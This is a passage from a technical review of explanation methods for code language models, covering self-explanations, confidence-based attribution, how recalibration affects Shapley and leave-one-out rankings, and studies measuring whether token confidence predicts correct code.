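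Some of Huang and colleagues' observations fit this description. ChatGPT gave words round scores such as 0.5 and 0.75, as a person might. When the researchers added examples with more precise scores, ChatGPT tended to copy them, and a copied score isn't evidence of how a word affected the new sentence. If "the" had a score of 0.163 in an example, it was likely to get 0.163 in the next sentence too.

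If models had special insight into their own outputs, they should explain those outputs better than other models can. In Rezaee and colleagues' main test, Gemma did this but Llama did not, as Gemma explained Llama's output slightly better than Llama did.

The wording of the request also affects the explanation. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asks models to explain their answers by editing the input. When the prompt told them to first identify the words that looked like evidence, their explanations became more like human ones but less faithful. A developer who asks for a clear justification of each line of code may likewise get a more convincing but less faithful explanation.

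Asking for an explanation can change the output. ChatGPT classified 92% of the reviews correctly when Huang and colleagues asked only for an answer, 88% when they also asked for word scores after the answer, and 85% when they asked for the scores first. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives this kind of interference as one reason to doubt self-explanations, and argues that existing tests of faithfulness do not suit them. A developer can avoid the interference by asking for the explanation in a separate message after the model has written the program.

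Training may improve these accounts. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) trains models on one-word explanations constructed to be more faithful than the models' own. The paper does not claim that these explanations are fully faithful, since nobody has the true ones to train on. An outsider could use this approach on a closed model only if the provider allowed customers to train it.

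Without such training, the model's account is most useful as a list of claims to check. Leave-one-out scores for a prompt with 20 requirements take 21 runs. If the model's account lists two of them as having shaped the code, a developer can check both in three runs, one with the original prompt and one with each of the two deleted in turn. The check takes more runs if the output varies by chance. It also works for the requirements that a surrogate ranks highest. It can expose a false claim of influence, but it will miss any influential requirement that is neither in the model's account nor ranked highly by the surrogate.

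## When a confidence-based explanation needs calibration

doCode, ASTrust and CodeQ use confidence for two purposes, and only one of them clearly needs calibration. Vitale and colleagues write that these methods need either a model's internal states or its token confidence, which makes their "performance dependent on model calibration". If that is true in general, a badly calibrated model's confidence is a poor basis for any explanation.

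### Two uses of confidence

A developer who decides to check a red node in an ASTrust tree is treating confidence as a sign of whether the code is correct, which requires the confidence to be calibrated. If only 60% of the tokens that a model gives 90% confidence are right, a node marked 90% looks much safer than it is. A fixed cut-off, such as the 0.6 that the ASTrust study used for acceptable confidence, is also unreliable because an overconfident model needs a higher one.

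A developer who has time to review only ten of fifty generated functions needs the wrong functions to have lower confidence than the right ones, but doesn't need the confidence scores to be calibrated. If every score were 20 points too high, they would still review the same ten.

The other use of confidence is to measure the influence of an input. CodeQ does this by comparing the probability of the same token in different contexts. Suppose a model gives `.lower` a probability of 90% when the prompt includes "Ignore case" and 30% when it does not. The requirement raised the probability by 60 percentage points, and an explanation that reports this change is faithful to the model even if the model is badly overconfident.

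Calibration does not guarantee a useful attribution either. A model that reported the same confidence in every program could be perfectly calibrated, but deleting a requirement would never change that confidence, so every requirement would score zero even if deleting it changed the code completely.

The criticism therefore applies more to ASTrust, whose developers accept that their explanations depend on calibration, than to CodeQ. Calibration can still affect a measure of influence, because adjusting a model's confidence changes the size of the attribution scores and sometimes their order.

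### Three ways to recalibrate a score

Recalibration adjusts the confidence of a model that has already finished training. The usual methods fit a function to held-out examples with known answers, then apply it to the model's scores. They are easiest to compare when the model chooses between two options. The probability *p* of one option then corresponds to a number called its log-odds:

$$\ell = \log\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad p = \sigma(\ell) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\ell}}$$

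Log-odds of 0 mean a probability of 50%, log-odds of 2 mean 88%, and log-odds of −2 mean 12%.

| Method | What it does to the score | Shapley values of the log-odds | Leave-one-out ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Divides the log-odds by a positive number *T* | All divided by *T* | Unchanged |
| Platt scaling | Replaces the log-odds with *aℓ* + *b* | All multiplied by *a* | Unchanged if *a* is positive |
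| Isotonic regression | Replaces the probability with a step function that never decreases | Order can change | Ties can appear, but no reversals |

*Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) describes Platt scaling and isotonic regression as the two most popular calibration methods. Temperature scaling is a simpler version of Platt scaling that adjusts a single number, the temperature. A temperature above 1 makes the model less confident. Guo and colleagues found that adjusting the temperature was often enough to calibrate a model. For one image classifier, it cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 16.5% to 1.3%.

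### Attributions that keep their order

The third column of the table follows from the Shapley formula, which is a weighted sum of changes in the value function. If recalibration turns each value *v(S)* into *av(S)* + *b*, the constant *b* cancels from every change:

$$[a\,v(S \cup \{i\}) + b] - [a\,v(S) + b] = a\,[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)]$$

Every Shapley value is therefore multiplied by *a*. At a temperature of 2, the scores are half as large, but their order, signs and shares of the total stay the same. When Shapley values are computed from the log-odds of a two-way choice, calibrating the model first changes only the scale of the explanation.

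Leave-one-out rankings are even more robust to calibration. The most important feature is the one whose deletion leaves the lowest score, and a strictly increasing calibration function cannot change which score is lowest. Isotonic regression can make two features tie because it is not strictly increasing and gives the same output to every score on a step.

Suppose the vowel prompt contains the task, the case rule ("Ignore case") and a worked example in which "Apple" produces "a" and "e". After writing `s`, the model chooses between `.lower` and ` if`, and for simplicity these are the only options. The log-odds of `.lower` in this table are constructed:

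| Features left in the prompt | Log-odds | Probability, temperature 1 | Probability, temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case rule | −2 | 0.119 | 0.269 |
| Worked example | −4 | 0.018 | 0.119 |
| Case rule and task | 1 | 0.731 | 0.622 |
| Worked example and task | 2 | 0.881 | 0.731 |
| All three | 3 | 0.953 | 0.818 |

At temperature 1, deleting the worked example from the full prompt lowers the probability by 0.222, and deleting the case rule lowers it by 0.072. At temperature 2, the drops are 0.195 and 0.087. The worked example has the higher leave-one-out score at both temperatures, but its score falls from about three times the case rule's to just over twice.

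### How recalibration can reverse a ranking

Shapley values of probabilities have no such protection, because the function that turns log-odds into probabilities is curved. With three features, most of the terms cancel when we subtract the score of feature 2 from that of feature 1:

$$\phi_1 - \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[v(1) - v(2)] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,[v(13) - v(23)]$$

Here *v*(13) is the value when the prompt contains features 1 and 3. Let feature 1 be the case rule, feature 2 the worked example and feature 3 the task. The first four rows of the table above then give these differences, where a positive number means that the case rule ranks higher:

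| Score explained | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | +0.5 | +0.25 |
| Probability | −0.024 | +0.021 |

In this constructed example, the Shapley values of the probability rank the worked example first at temperature 1 and the case rule first at temperature 2. If temperature 2 calibrates the model, calibration reverses their order, even though it doesn't change the network's raw scores for any prompt.

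The reversal happens because a given change in log-odds moves the probability most when it is near 50%. The case rule has its advantage when the task is missing, where the probability of `.lower` is low. A higher temperature moves those probabilities towards 50%, so the advantage has a larger effect on the probability. But both differences in the bottom row are small, so a developer who treated the two features as equally important would lose little.

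Researchers have found similar disagreements in simpler models. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) examines a linear probability model and finds that the most important feature, and even the sign of a feature's score, can depend on whether the explanation concerns the probability, the log-odds or the final decision. The disagreement between probability and log-odds disappears when the overall variance is low. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) also reports that the most important features rank differently for log-odds than for probabilities, and attributes the difference to the nonlinear relationship between the two.

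The best scale depends on the purpose. Log-odds suit a developer who wants to know what pushed the model towards a token, while probabilities suit one who wants to know how often the output would change. The explanation should specify which scale it uses.

### More than two options and more than one token

A real code model chooses among thousands of tokens. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, give the formula for changing the temperature when only the probabilities are available. The new probability of token *k* is

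$$p_T(k) = \frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

The sum covers every token in the vocabulary, so the result depends on the other tokens' probabilities as well as the token's own. Suppose a token has a probability of 50%. If a single other token has the remaining 50%, the first token stays at 50% at temperature 2. If fifty other tokens have 1% each, it falls to about 12%. No function of the token's confidence alone can produce both results, and an interface that lists at most 20 alternatives does not return enough information to calculate the second one exactly.

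The ratio between two tokens' probabilities avoids this problem because the sum cancels. Temperature scaling divides the difference between the logprobs of `.lower` and ` if` by *T*, however many other tokens there are. To explain why the model wrote one token and not the other, an explainer can use this difference as the value function, provided that the interface lists both tokens for every changed prompt. Temperature scaling then only rescales the Shapley values.

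Changing the temperature of a whole output with several tokens would require a sum over every possible output, which means 10¹⁵⁰ terms for 30 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000. Software therefore applies the temperature to each token separately, and Mattei and Loureiro show that this is a different operation. In their two-token example, raising the temperature can even make the whole output less varied. The first token has two almost equally likely options. The slightly likelier one leads to a second token with two equally likely options, while the other leads to a nearly certain token. A higher temperature makes the model take the predictable branch more often.

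Token-by-token temperature can therefore reverse rankings that a single increasing function would preserve. The table compares two pairs of token confidences, again constructed, and assumes that each token has one rival:

| Token confidences at temperature 1 | Mean, temperature 1 | Mean, temperature 2 | Product, temperature 1 | Product, temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.50 | 0.745 | 0.704 | 0.495 | 0.454 |
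| 0.80 and 0.70 | 0.750 | 0.636 | 0.560 | 0.403 |

If the pairs are two nodes in a syntax tree, the first node has the lower average confidence at temperature 1 but the higher average at temperature 2. A tool that averages token confidence would therefore point the developer to a different node after calibration. Using the median does not help, because the median of two numbers is their mean. Ranking the nodes by their lowest token confidence gives the same order at both temperatures, because 0.50 is below 0.70 at temperature 1 and below 0.60 at temperature 2.

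Changing the temperature can change which requirement ranks highest, because it can reorder the products of token probabilities. Suppose the target is two tokens long. The first row gives the tokens' probabilities after the explainer deletes one requirement, and the second row gives them after it deletes another. At temperature 1, the first deletion leaves the target less likely than the second does, so the first requirement has the higher leave-one-out score. At temperature 2, the second requirement has the higher score. Recalibration preserves leave-one-out rankings only when it applies one increasing function to the single score that the explainer uses.

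### Saturation

Probabilities can hide an influence altogether when the model is almost certain. In the following constructed example, deleting a requirement lowers the log-odds of a token by 3 in both rows:

| Log-odds before and after deletion | Probability before | Probability after | Fall in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 5 | 0.9997 | 0.9933 | 0.006 |
| 1 and −2 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.61 |

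The requirement in the second row looks nearly 100 times as influential, although both deletions change the log-odds equally. If an interface returns different logprobs for identical requests, the fall of 0.006 could be indistinguishable from noise.

Overconfident models are more likely to produce results like those in the first row. Recalibrating such a model at temperature 2 would turn the 0.006 drop in confidence into a drop of 0.058, which makes the influence easier to see without changing what the network computes. Using log-odds has the same benefit and requires no calibration data.

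Log-probabilities, which Monteiro Paes and colleagues use when an interface supplies them, solve only part of the problem. They still reflect changes when a token is unlikely, but they change little when it is almost certain. A drop in the token's log-odds from 8 to 5 lowers its log-probability by 0.006, while an equal drop from 1 to −2 lowers it by 1.81.

Whether saturation is a fault depends on what the developer wants to know. A value of 0.006 is the right answer to whether deleting the requirement would change the code, because the model would almost always write the same token without it. The value is misleading if the developer wants to know what made the model so certain.

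### Models that stay confident on nonsense

Perturbation methods rely on the assumption that a model becomes less confident when the input loses something the model needs. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) tested this with input reduction, which repeatedly deletes the least important word from an input as long as the model's answer stays the same. They applied it to answering questions about a passage, answering questions about an image, and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

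One passage describes how Nikola Tesla spent the investor John Jacob Astor's money on experiments in Colorado Springs. The question was "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" Input reduction cut the question to the single word "did". The model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

The reduced inputs averaged about two words or fewer on all three tasks. People scored 81 on the passages with the original questions but 32 with the reduced ones, and their accuracy on the images fell from 76% to 41%. When asked to choose between a reduced input and one with words deleted at random, they chose each about half the time.

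Feng and colleagues blame the model for this, although it looks like a serious problem for confidence-based attribution. In another example, the model must say where the Broncos, an American football team, practised for the Super Bowl, using a passage that names practice sites for both teams. If "Broncos" is deleted, a person can't answer the question, but the model's answer and confidence hardly change. A leave-one-out explanation would correctly give "Broncos" a low score, which would expose the model's fault.

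Leave-one-out does not expose every such fault, because some appear only after several deletions. The scores can also be unstable. In one question about a contest to win a free advertisement, deleting a single, seemingly unimportant word changed "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important. A developer would therefore be wrong to treat the first set of scores as a lasting account of which words the model relies on.

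Feng and colleagues argue that temperature scaling would not solve the problem. It matches confidence to accuracy over a whole set of inputs, so it does not correct overconfidence on particular ones, such as a question reduced to "did". Training the models further to be uncertain about reduced inputs did help. The models' accuracy on normal inputs barely changed, and the average length of the reduced passage questions rose from 2.3 to 5.0 words. After this training, the Tesla question shrank only to "spend Astor money on ?", with a confidence of 0.52.

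Only the provider can make this change to a closed model's weights. The study also predates current code models and used small models, each trained for one task, so its figures are a poor guide to how a current model responds to half a prompt.

In *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, three of the same researchers, Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), argued that calibration is not enough to fix confidence-based explanations and proposed replacing confidence. They measured how many of the most similar training examples shared the model's prediction, and how much this number fell when they deleted a word. On film reviews averaging 20 words, their method highlighted 3.7 words per review, compared with 5.8 for ordinary leave-one-out scores.

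The nearest-neighbour scores agreed better with people's judgements than ordinary leave-one-out scores did, which is evidence that they are plausible but not that they are faithful to the model. In the phrase "talented and terribly charismatic", the leave-one-out scores counted "terribly" against a positive verdict, which seems wrong to an English speaker. But if the word did lower the model's confidence in that verdict, a faithful explanation should report it. The nearest-neighbour method also needs the model's internal representations of its training data, so it can't be used on closed models.

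*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) changes the inputs instead. It argues that altered inputs should resemble those the model saw in training, so that the explanation matches what people take it to mean. For a code prompt, this might mean replacing "Return a sorted list" with "Return a list" instead of leaving a gap. A developer can do this with text-only access.

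### The argument that attribution needs calibration too

Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) argue in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* that measures of influence need calibration. They call calibration a fundamental prerequisite for reliable explanations and support this claim with two theorems and experiments.

The first theorem concerns how much a set of features *S* improves a model's performance across a dataset. They measure the improvement by the fall in cross-entropy loss compared with inputs in which every feature is perturbed. If *Y* is the right answer and *f_S* the model's prediction from the features in *S*, the improvement is

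$$v(S) = D_{KL}(P_Y \,\|\, f_\emptyset) + I(f_S, Y) - CE(f_S)$$

The first term measures how far the model's predictions on fully perturbed inputs are from the overall frequencies of the answers. The second is the information the prediction contains about the right answer, and the third is the calibration error. A larger calibration error therefore reduces the apparent value of the features.

The proof is consistent with separating the two uses of confidence, because *v*(*S*) compares predictions with right answers. Calibration should matter to a team that wants to know which parts of its prompts help a model write correct code, but not to a developer who wants to know which requirement made the model write `.lower`, because the developer's question is not about correctness.

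The second theorem, which covers explanations of single predictions, bounds how far an explanation can be from the one the same model would have if it were perfectly calibrated. But the calibrated model is a different model, so an explanation can differ from its explanation and still be faithful to the actual model. The bound is also too loose to be informative. For it to hold with 95% probability, the bound on the mean squared difference must be at least 4.9, but that difference can never exceed 4 for Shapley values computed from probabilities.

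Decker and colleagues tested tabular and image models and found that many were badly miscalibrated on perturbed inputs. Ordinary temperature scaling sometimes made this worse, raising one image model's largest calibration error from 0.262 to 0.306. Guo and colleagues had assumed that calibration data resembles the data on which people use the model. That assumption doesn't hold when a model calibrated on normal prompts is given one with half its requirements missing.

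To calibrate a model's confidence on perturbed inputs, ReCalX groups the inputs by how many features are missing and fits a separate temperature for each group. It cut the largest calibration error by 80% to 97% for the image models. It also improved the ranking of features in a test that removes the top features and retrains the model. On an electricity dataset, removing the top three features raised the loss by 33% with the ReCalX ranking, compared with 24% with the original ranking. This shows that the new ranking was better at finding features that carry information about the answer. Because the test trains new models, it is weaker evidence about which features the original model relied on.

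ReCalX can also reverse feature rankings that ordinary temperature scaling preserves, though it never changes the model's most likely answer. In the constructed vowel example, the case rule led the worked example by 0.5 in log-odds. With a temperature of 3 for prompts that keep one feature and 1 for prompts that keep two, the worked example would lead by 0.17.

Scafarto, Posocco and Bonnefoy (2022), in *Calibrate to Interpret*, found similar benefits for image classifiers. Calibration changed the maps of important pixels, especially for two methods that use only the model's output scores. To test faithfulness, they blurred pixels in order of importance and measured how quickly the model's confidence fell relative to its starting level. With these two methods, confidence generally fell faster for calibrated models, while results for gradient-based methods changed little. Saturation may be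 part of the reason, since an overconfident classifier's probabilities hardly move until much of the image is blurred. However, the researchers tested each map only on the model that produced it. Their results therefore show that calibrated models can be easier to explain, but not that the maps of uncalibrated models misdescribed those models.

Neither study tested language models or code. Their results are a good reason to check whether an attribution changes with the scale or the temperature, but they do not show that miscalibration makes an attribution wrong.

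### Whether comparing text avoids the problem

FeatureSHAP does not use probabilities, so recalibrating the reported confidence cannot affect its scores. Vitale and colleagues are right that this removes a dependence on those probabilities, but it also discards the information they carry.

The models in the experiments used greedy decoding, so a comparator detects a change only if a different token becomes the most probable. In the constructed table for the vowel prompt, deleting the worked example lowers the probability of `.lower` from 95% to 73%, and deleting the case rule lowers it to 88%. The model still writes `.lower` in both cases, so if nothing else in the program changes, both requirements score zero.

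This is an extreme form of saturation. Greedy decoding corresponds to a temperature of zero, at which the favoured token has a probability of 1 until another overtakes it. Sampling restores some of the lost information, because `.lower` would then be missing from about 5% of the outputs for the full prompt and 27% of those without the worked example. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 40 runs of each prompt.

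A comparator also has its own scale, and the choice of scale can change a Shapley ranking just as temperature can. CodeBLEU's scale is no better justified than probability's. Suppose the similarity to the original program is 0.4 with only the case rule, 0.1 with only the worked example, 0.6 with the case rule and the task, and 0.8 with the worked example and the task (constructed numbers). The case rule's Shapley value is then 0.05 higher than the worked example's. If a stricter comparator squared each similarity, the four programs would stay in the same order, but the worked example's Shapley value would be 0.065 higher than the case rule's.

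Comparing text also provides no evidence that the code is correct. The comparator measures similarity to whatever the model first wrote, so if that was the buggy vowel function, high similarity means the bug is probably still there. To judge whether the code works, a developer needs either tests or a confidence score with evidence of how often code with that score is correct.

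## How well confidence tracks correctness in code models

Researchers measure how often code with a given confidence score is correct by running a model on many programming tasks, recording a score for each output and checking the outputs separately, usually with tests. The raw scores of code models usually match these success rates poorly. Recalibration brings the scores closer, but they are often little better than assigning the model's average success rate to every output.

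### Two measures of calibration

The expected calibration error (ECE) compares confidence with success in groups. A researcher sorts the outputs into bins by confidence, finds the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct outputs in each bin, and averages the gaps. If bin *m* holds *n_m* of the *n* outputs, then

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\text{correct}_m - \text{confidence}_m\big|$$

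The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between each output's confidence *p_i* and its result *o_i*, which is 1 if the output is correct and 0 if not:

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both. A Brier score means little without a reference, because a model that is nearly always right can get a low one by always reporting high confidence. The usual reference is *r*(1 − *r*), the score a model would get by reporting its overall success rate *r*, or base rate, as its confidence in every output. The skill score is the fraction by which the model's Brier score improves on that reference, so 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than the base rate and a negative score is worse.

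Suppose a model writes 200 programs. It reports a confidence of 0.9 for 100 of them, and 60 of those pass their tests. It reports 0.6 for the other 100, and 50 of those pass. The gaps are 0.3 and 0.1, so the calibration error is 0.20. The Brier score is

$$\frac{60(0.1)^2 + 40(0.9)^2 + 50(0.4)^2 + 50(0.6)^2}{200} = 0.295$$

Of the 200 programs, 110 pass, so the base rate is 0.55 and the reference score is 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475. A developer would do better to assume that every program has a 55% chance of passing than to use the model's confidence.

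| Confidence reported | Calibration error | Brier score | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6, as the model reports it | 0.20 | 0.295 | −0.19 |
| 0.55 for every program | 0 | 0.2475 | 0 |
| 0.6 and 0.5, after perfect recalibration | 0 | 0.245 | 0.01 |

Recalibration removes the whole calibration error here but gains almost nothing over the base rate, because the two groups of programs pass at nearly the same rate. It can't add a distinction that the original scores didn't make. Spiess and colleagues warn about a version of this problem, which they call bucket collapse. When a score is only weakly related to correctness, recalibration pushes all the values towards the base rate, and the calibration error looks excellent. They recommend reading calibration error alongside the skill score, and note that the German weather service treats a skill score of 0.05 as the minimum for a good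 forecast.

### What counts as correct code

All of these numbers depend on how the researcher judges whether an output is correct. The strictest criterion, an exact match with code that a programmer wrote, is easy to apply but rejects working programs that differ only in a variable name. Running tests allows for different solutions, but the result depends on which tests are run. The buggy vowel function from earlier passes if every test uses lower-case words and fails if one uses "Apple", so adding a test can change a model's measured calibration.

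Spiess and colleagues labelled GPT-3.5's line completions both by whether they passed the tests and by whether they matched the original line. About 33% passed and 24% matched, and roughly half of those that passed did not match. Some exact matches also failed because some tests were flaky, so the same code could pass or fail depending on things like the network or the order in which tests ran. The paper reports that 6.89% of the exact matches failed this way, but its other figures are consistent only if 6.89% is a share of all completions, which would mean that more than a quarter of the exact matches failed.

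Calibration also depended on how correctness was labeled. The researchers found that, without rescaling, confidence was well calibrated only for exact matches in code completion, and poorly calibrated for passing tests. This makes some sense, since a language model learns to predict the text that people wrote.

A third option is to count code as correct if nobody edits it later. This is closer to what a developer cares about, and a company could collect such labels from ordinary use. But programmers also edit working code for style, and a bug can go unnoticed for years.

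### The early reference study

Spiess and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, Codex and CodeGen2, an open model with 16 billion parameters, on three tasks. The models wrote short Python functions (164 problems from HumanEval and 880 from MBPP), completed single lines in 1,988 functions from real Python projects, and repaired one-line bugs (120 from Defects4J and 3,000 from SStubs, a larger collection without tests).

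The researchers measured confidence in several ways. Two measures were the average and the product of the token probabilities from when the model wrote the code. For the others, they showed the model its own code and either asked it to state its confidence as a number, or asked whether the code was correct and used the probability of the answer "True". The table gives the skill scores for GPT-3.5 before and after Platt scaling, which the researchers fitted on four fifths of the data and applied to the rest.

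| Confidence measure | Line completion | HumanEval | MBPP | Defects4J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | −0.87 → 0.08 | −0.18 → −0.02 | −0.09 → 0.00 | −3.39 → −0.03 |
| Product of token probabilities | −0.03 → 0.07 | −1.70 → 0.15 | −2.50 → 0.07 | −0.63 → −0.05 |
| Probability of "True" | −0.13 → 0.00 | −0.47 → 0.12 | −0.64 → 0.09 | 0.05 → 0.05 |
| Stated number | −0.92 → 0.00 | −0.24 → −0.05 | −0.17 → 0.02 | −2.72 → −0.09 |

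Nearly all the raw scores are worse than the base rate. The average token probability does worst where the model usually fails, since it stays high whether or not the code works. The product of the token probabilities is too low on whole functions, because it shrinks with every token and is near zero even for a good function of ordinary length. On MBPP, GPT-3.5 solved 72% of the problems and the product's calibration error was 0.71, which means its confidence was close to zero on almost every problem. Code length and task difficulty therefore strongly affect which measure looks better calibrated.

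Across all models, tasks and measures, rescaling cut the average calibration error from 0.32 to 0.03, but the zeros in the table suggest that much of this drop comes from bucket collapse. The remaining skill is modest, at most 0.15, and for bug repair rescaling mostly left no useful skill.

### Finer scores and separate groups of tasks

Confidence may have failed to track correctness in bug repair because the researchers averaged it over the whole sequence. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* that most tokens in a repaired program copy the old code, so a whole-sequence score mostly reflects trivial choices. For example, if a model repairs the vowel function by rewriting its line with `.lower()` added, only a few tokens involve a real decision.

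The study tested 14 models on repairing bugs, repairing security vulnerabilities and revising code in response to reviewers' comments. Of five confidence scores, the probability of the least likely token was the best throughout. This fits the earlier finding that a program's uncertainty is concentrated in a few decisive tokens. Outsiders with access to token probabilities can compute this minimum as easily as an average. They can't compute another of the scores, which weights tokens by attention, because commercial interfaces don't reveal attention.

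Lin and colleagues also grouped the samples into clusters of similar content and fitted a separate Platt scaling to each cluster, instead of a single one to all the samples. This helped most with reviewers' comments and less with repairing bugs and vulnerabilities.

A single calibration across all programs can be accurate on average but still inaccurate for every user. Suppose a model writes half its programs in Python and half in Rust, and reports 70% confidence in each one. If 85% of the Python programs and 55% of the Rust programs work, the model is calibrated overall, but it is overconfident by 15 percentage points for a developer who writes only Rust. Multicalibration requires the confidence to match the success rate within each group of programs as well as overall.

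Campos, Kuschnereit and Ulges (2025), in *Multicalibration for LLM-based Code Generation*, tested multicalibration with groups based on programming language, code length and complexity. They used three recent open-weight models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a version of DeepSeek-R1, on several benchmarks, one of which covers 40 programming languages. They report gains in skill score of up to 1.03 over the raw token probabilities and 0.37 over ordinary recalibration.

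The second figure is large for this field, but the model's confidence may not account for all of it. In the Python and Rust example, the reported confidence is the same for every program, so it carries no information. Replacing it with 85% and 55% would still give a skill score of about 0.11, from knowing the language alone. This hardly matters to a developer, who can see a program's language and length in its text. But a better score obtained this way isn't evidence that the model's token probabilities indicate where its code is wrong.

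### Choosing which predictions to accept

Better calibration is useful only if it leads to better decisions. *Beyond Confidence* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) tested whether it does when each of a model's answers is either accepted automatically or passed to a person. In these tests, better calibration scores did not consistently mean better choices about which predictions to accept.

The evaluation used two tasks in which the model classifies existing code. In vulnerability detection, it labels C functions from two open-source projects as vulnerable or clean. In defect prediction, it sorts C and C++ programs from a competition site into those that work, give wrong output, run too long or crash. The seven open models were CodeBERT, RoBERTa, GraphCodeBERT, StarCoder-3B, CodeLlama-7B, DeepSeek-Coder-7B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, all fine-tuned for the tasks. They were right 76% to 85% of the time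 on defect prediction but only 60% to 64% on vulnerability detection, where always choosing the more common label would be right 54% of the time.

The study describes thirteen uncertainty signals. Seven are computed from the probabilities the model gives to the possible labels, such as the highest probability, the gap between the top two, and entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread. The other six measure how much the answer varies when random parts of the network are switched off or between separately trained copies of the model. An outsider could not compute those six for a closed model.

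Rathnasuriya and Yang then applied temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression. To measure how well confidence separates correct predictions from wrong ones, they rejected the least confident predictions first and averaged the accuracy of the rest over all rejection rates. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, this average would equal the model's accuracy with nothing rejected, which is 0.63 for CodeBERT on vulnerabilities.

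Most raw confidence signals were poorly calibrated but still useful for selecting predictions. Calibration errors ranged from 2% to 49% on vulnerabilities and reached 72% on defects. CodeBERT averaged about 0.754 accuracy on vulnerabilities with several signals whose calibration errors ranged from 12% to more than 35%.

Recalibration mostly changed the signals' calibration error, not their average accuracy. Isotonic regression cut the calibration error of CodeBERT's entropy from 12.9% to 2.2% on vulnerabilities, while the average accuracy stayed near 0.754. On defects, it cut the error of mutual information from 72% to 0.1%, but mutual information remained one of the worst signals for choosing predictions. Its average accuracies were 0.77 to 0.84 across the models, compared with 0.92 to 0.93 for the strongest signals. Temperature scaling, applied directly to the signals, sometimes made calibration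 worse.

Part of this result was guaranteed, because temperature scaling and Platt scaling with a positive slope don't reorder the outputs. Isotonic regression, however, creates ties, which can be harmful. If a developer's cut-off falls among many predictions with the same score, the choice of which ones to accept is arbitrary.

Calibration can still matter when a developer sets a fixed cut-off. In the example with 200 programs, accepting every program that scores 0.9 or above lets through 100, of which 40 fail. Recalibration keeps the programs in the same order, but none then scores above 0.6, so the same rule accepts none. Rathnasuriya and Yang recommend instead deciding what error rate is tolerable among accepted predictions, choosing a cut-off that meets it on labelled data, and then checking that cut-off on fresh data. This method needs labels, as recalibration does, but the scores can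 stay uncalibrated.

The argument about order does not apply to group-based methods, because they correct different groups of outputs differently. For example, raising confidence in Python programs from 70% to 85% and lowering it in Rust programs from 70% to 55% ranks the Python programs above the Rust programs, when previously they were tied. Rathnasuriya and Yang did not test such methods.

The study's main limit is that it covers only classification. The researchers left out code generation because uncertainty there involves many tokens and errors that build on one another. The mathematical point about order holds for any score, but the accuracies and calibration errors are weak evidence of how a large model would do when writing a program. The published tables also appear to contain mistakes. For defects, RoBERTa and GraphCodeBERT have identical calibration results despite different accuracies,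 so the evidence there may come from only six models.

### Lines, tokens and syntax nodes

Most of the studies so far give one score to a whole output, whereas a display such as ASTrust marks particular pieces of code. Good calibration for whole functions does not carry over to the pieces. Suppose a model gives 100 ten-line functions a confidence of 80% each, and 80 of them work. If each failing function has one wrong line, 980 of the 1,000 lines are right. A label of "80%" beside every line would be 18 percentage points too low and wouldn't help anyone find the 20 wrong lines.

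Even when token confidences are well calibrated, their median can overstate the chance that a larger piece of code is correct. For example, if a syntax node has three tokens with perfectly calibrated confidences of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.55, the median is 0.99, but the chance that all three tokens are right is at most 0.55.

Checking calibration for individual tokens and lines requires knowing which ones are wrong, and a failed test does not show that. In *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, Gros and Devanbu (2025) identified them by having stronger models repair the failing programs with as few changes as possible. A token counts as correct if the smallest working repair keeps it and inserts nothing directly before it, and a line counts as correct if all its tokens are correct.

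The same bug can have two reasonable locations. In the vowel function, inserting `.lower()` after `s` would mark the next token, ` if`, as wrong. Another programmer might add the capital vowels to `"aeiou"` instead, and if the tests accept that version, the error would be in the string. Gros and Devanbu acknowledge that their repairs are only approximately minimal. They also had to drop failing programs that nobody could repair, including about 400 of GPT-4o's 694 failures on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems. The remaining failures are probably easier to fix.

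They compared five ways of scoring code written by the closed model GPT-4o and the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The table shows the results for GPT-4o's lines. The last column is the chance that a correct line scores higher than an incorrect one, where guessing gives 0.5.

| Source of the confidence | Skill score, raw | Skill score, rescaled | Chance of ranking two lines correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
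| Lowest token probability in the line | −0.34 | 0.03 | 0.61 |
| Agreement among repeated samples | −0.13 | 0.13 | 0.72 |
| Number stated by GPT-4o | −0.18 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| Classifier reading a 0.5-billion-parameter model | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.76 |
| Classifier reading a 7-billion-parameter model | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.78 |

Token probability comes last, which is a serious problem for displays built on it. Even after recalibration, its skill score on GPT-4o's code is only 0.03 for lines and 0.02 for individual tokens, and on Qwen's code it is close to zero at both levels. Poor calibration, the usual criticism of such displays, therefore doesn't explain the low scores. Token probability mostly fails to separate good lines from bad ones, so colouring GPT-4o's code by it would show the model's probabilities faithfully but give very little help in finding bugs.

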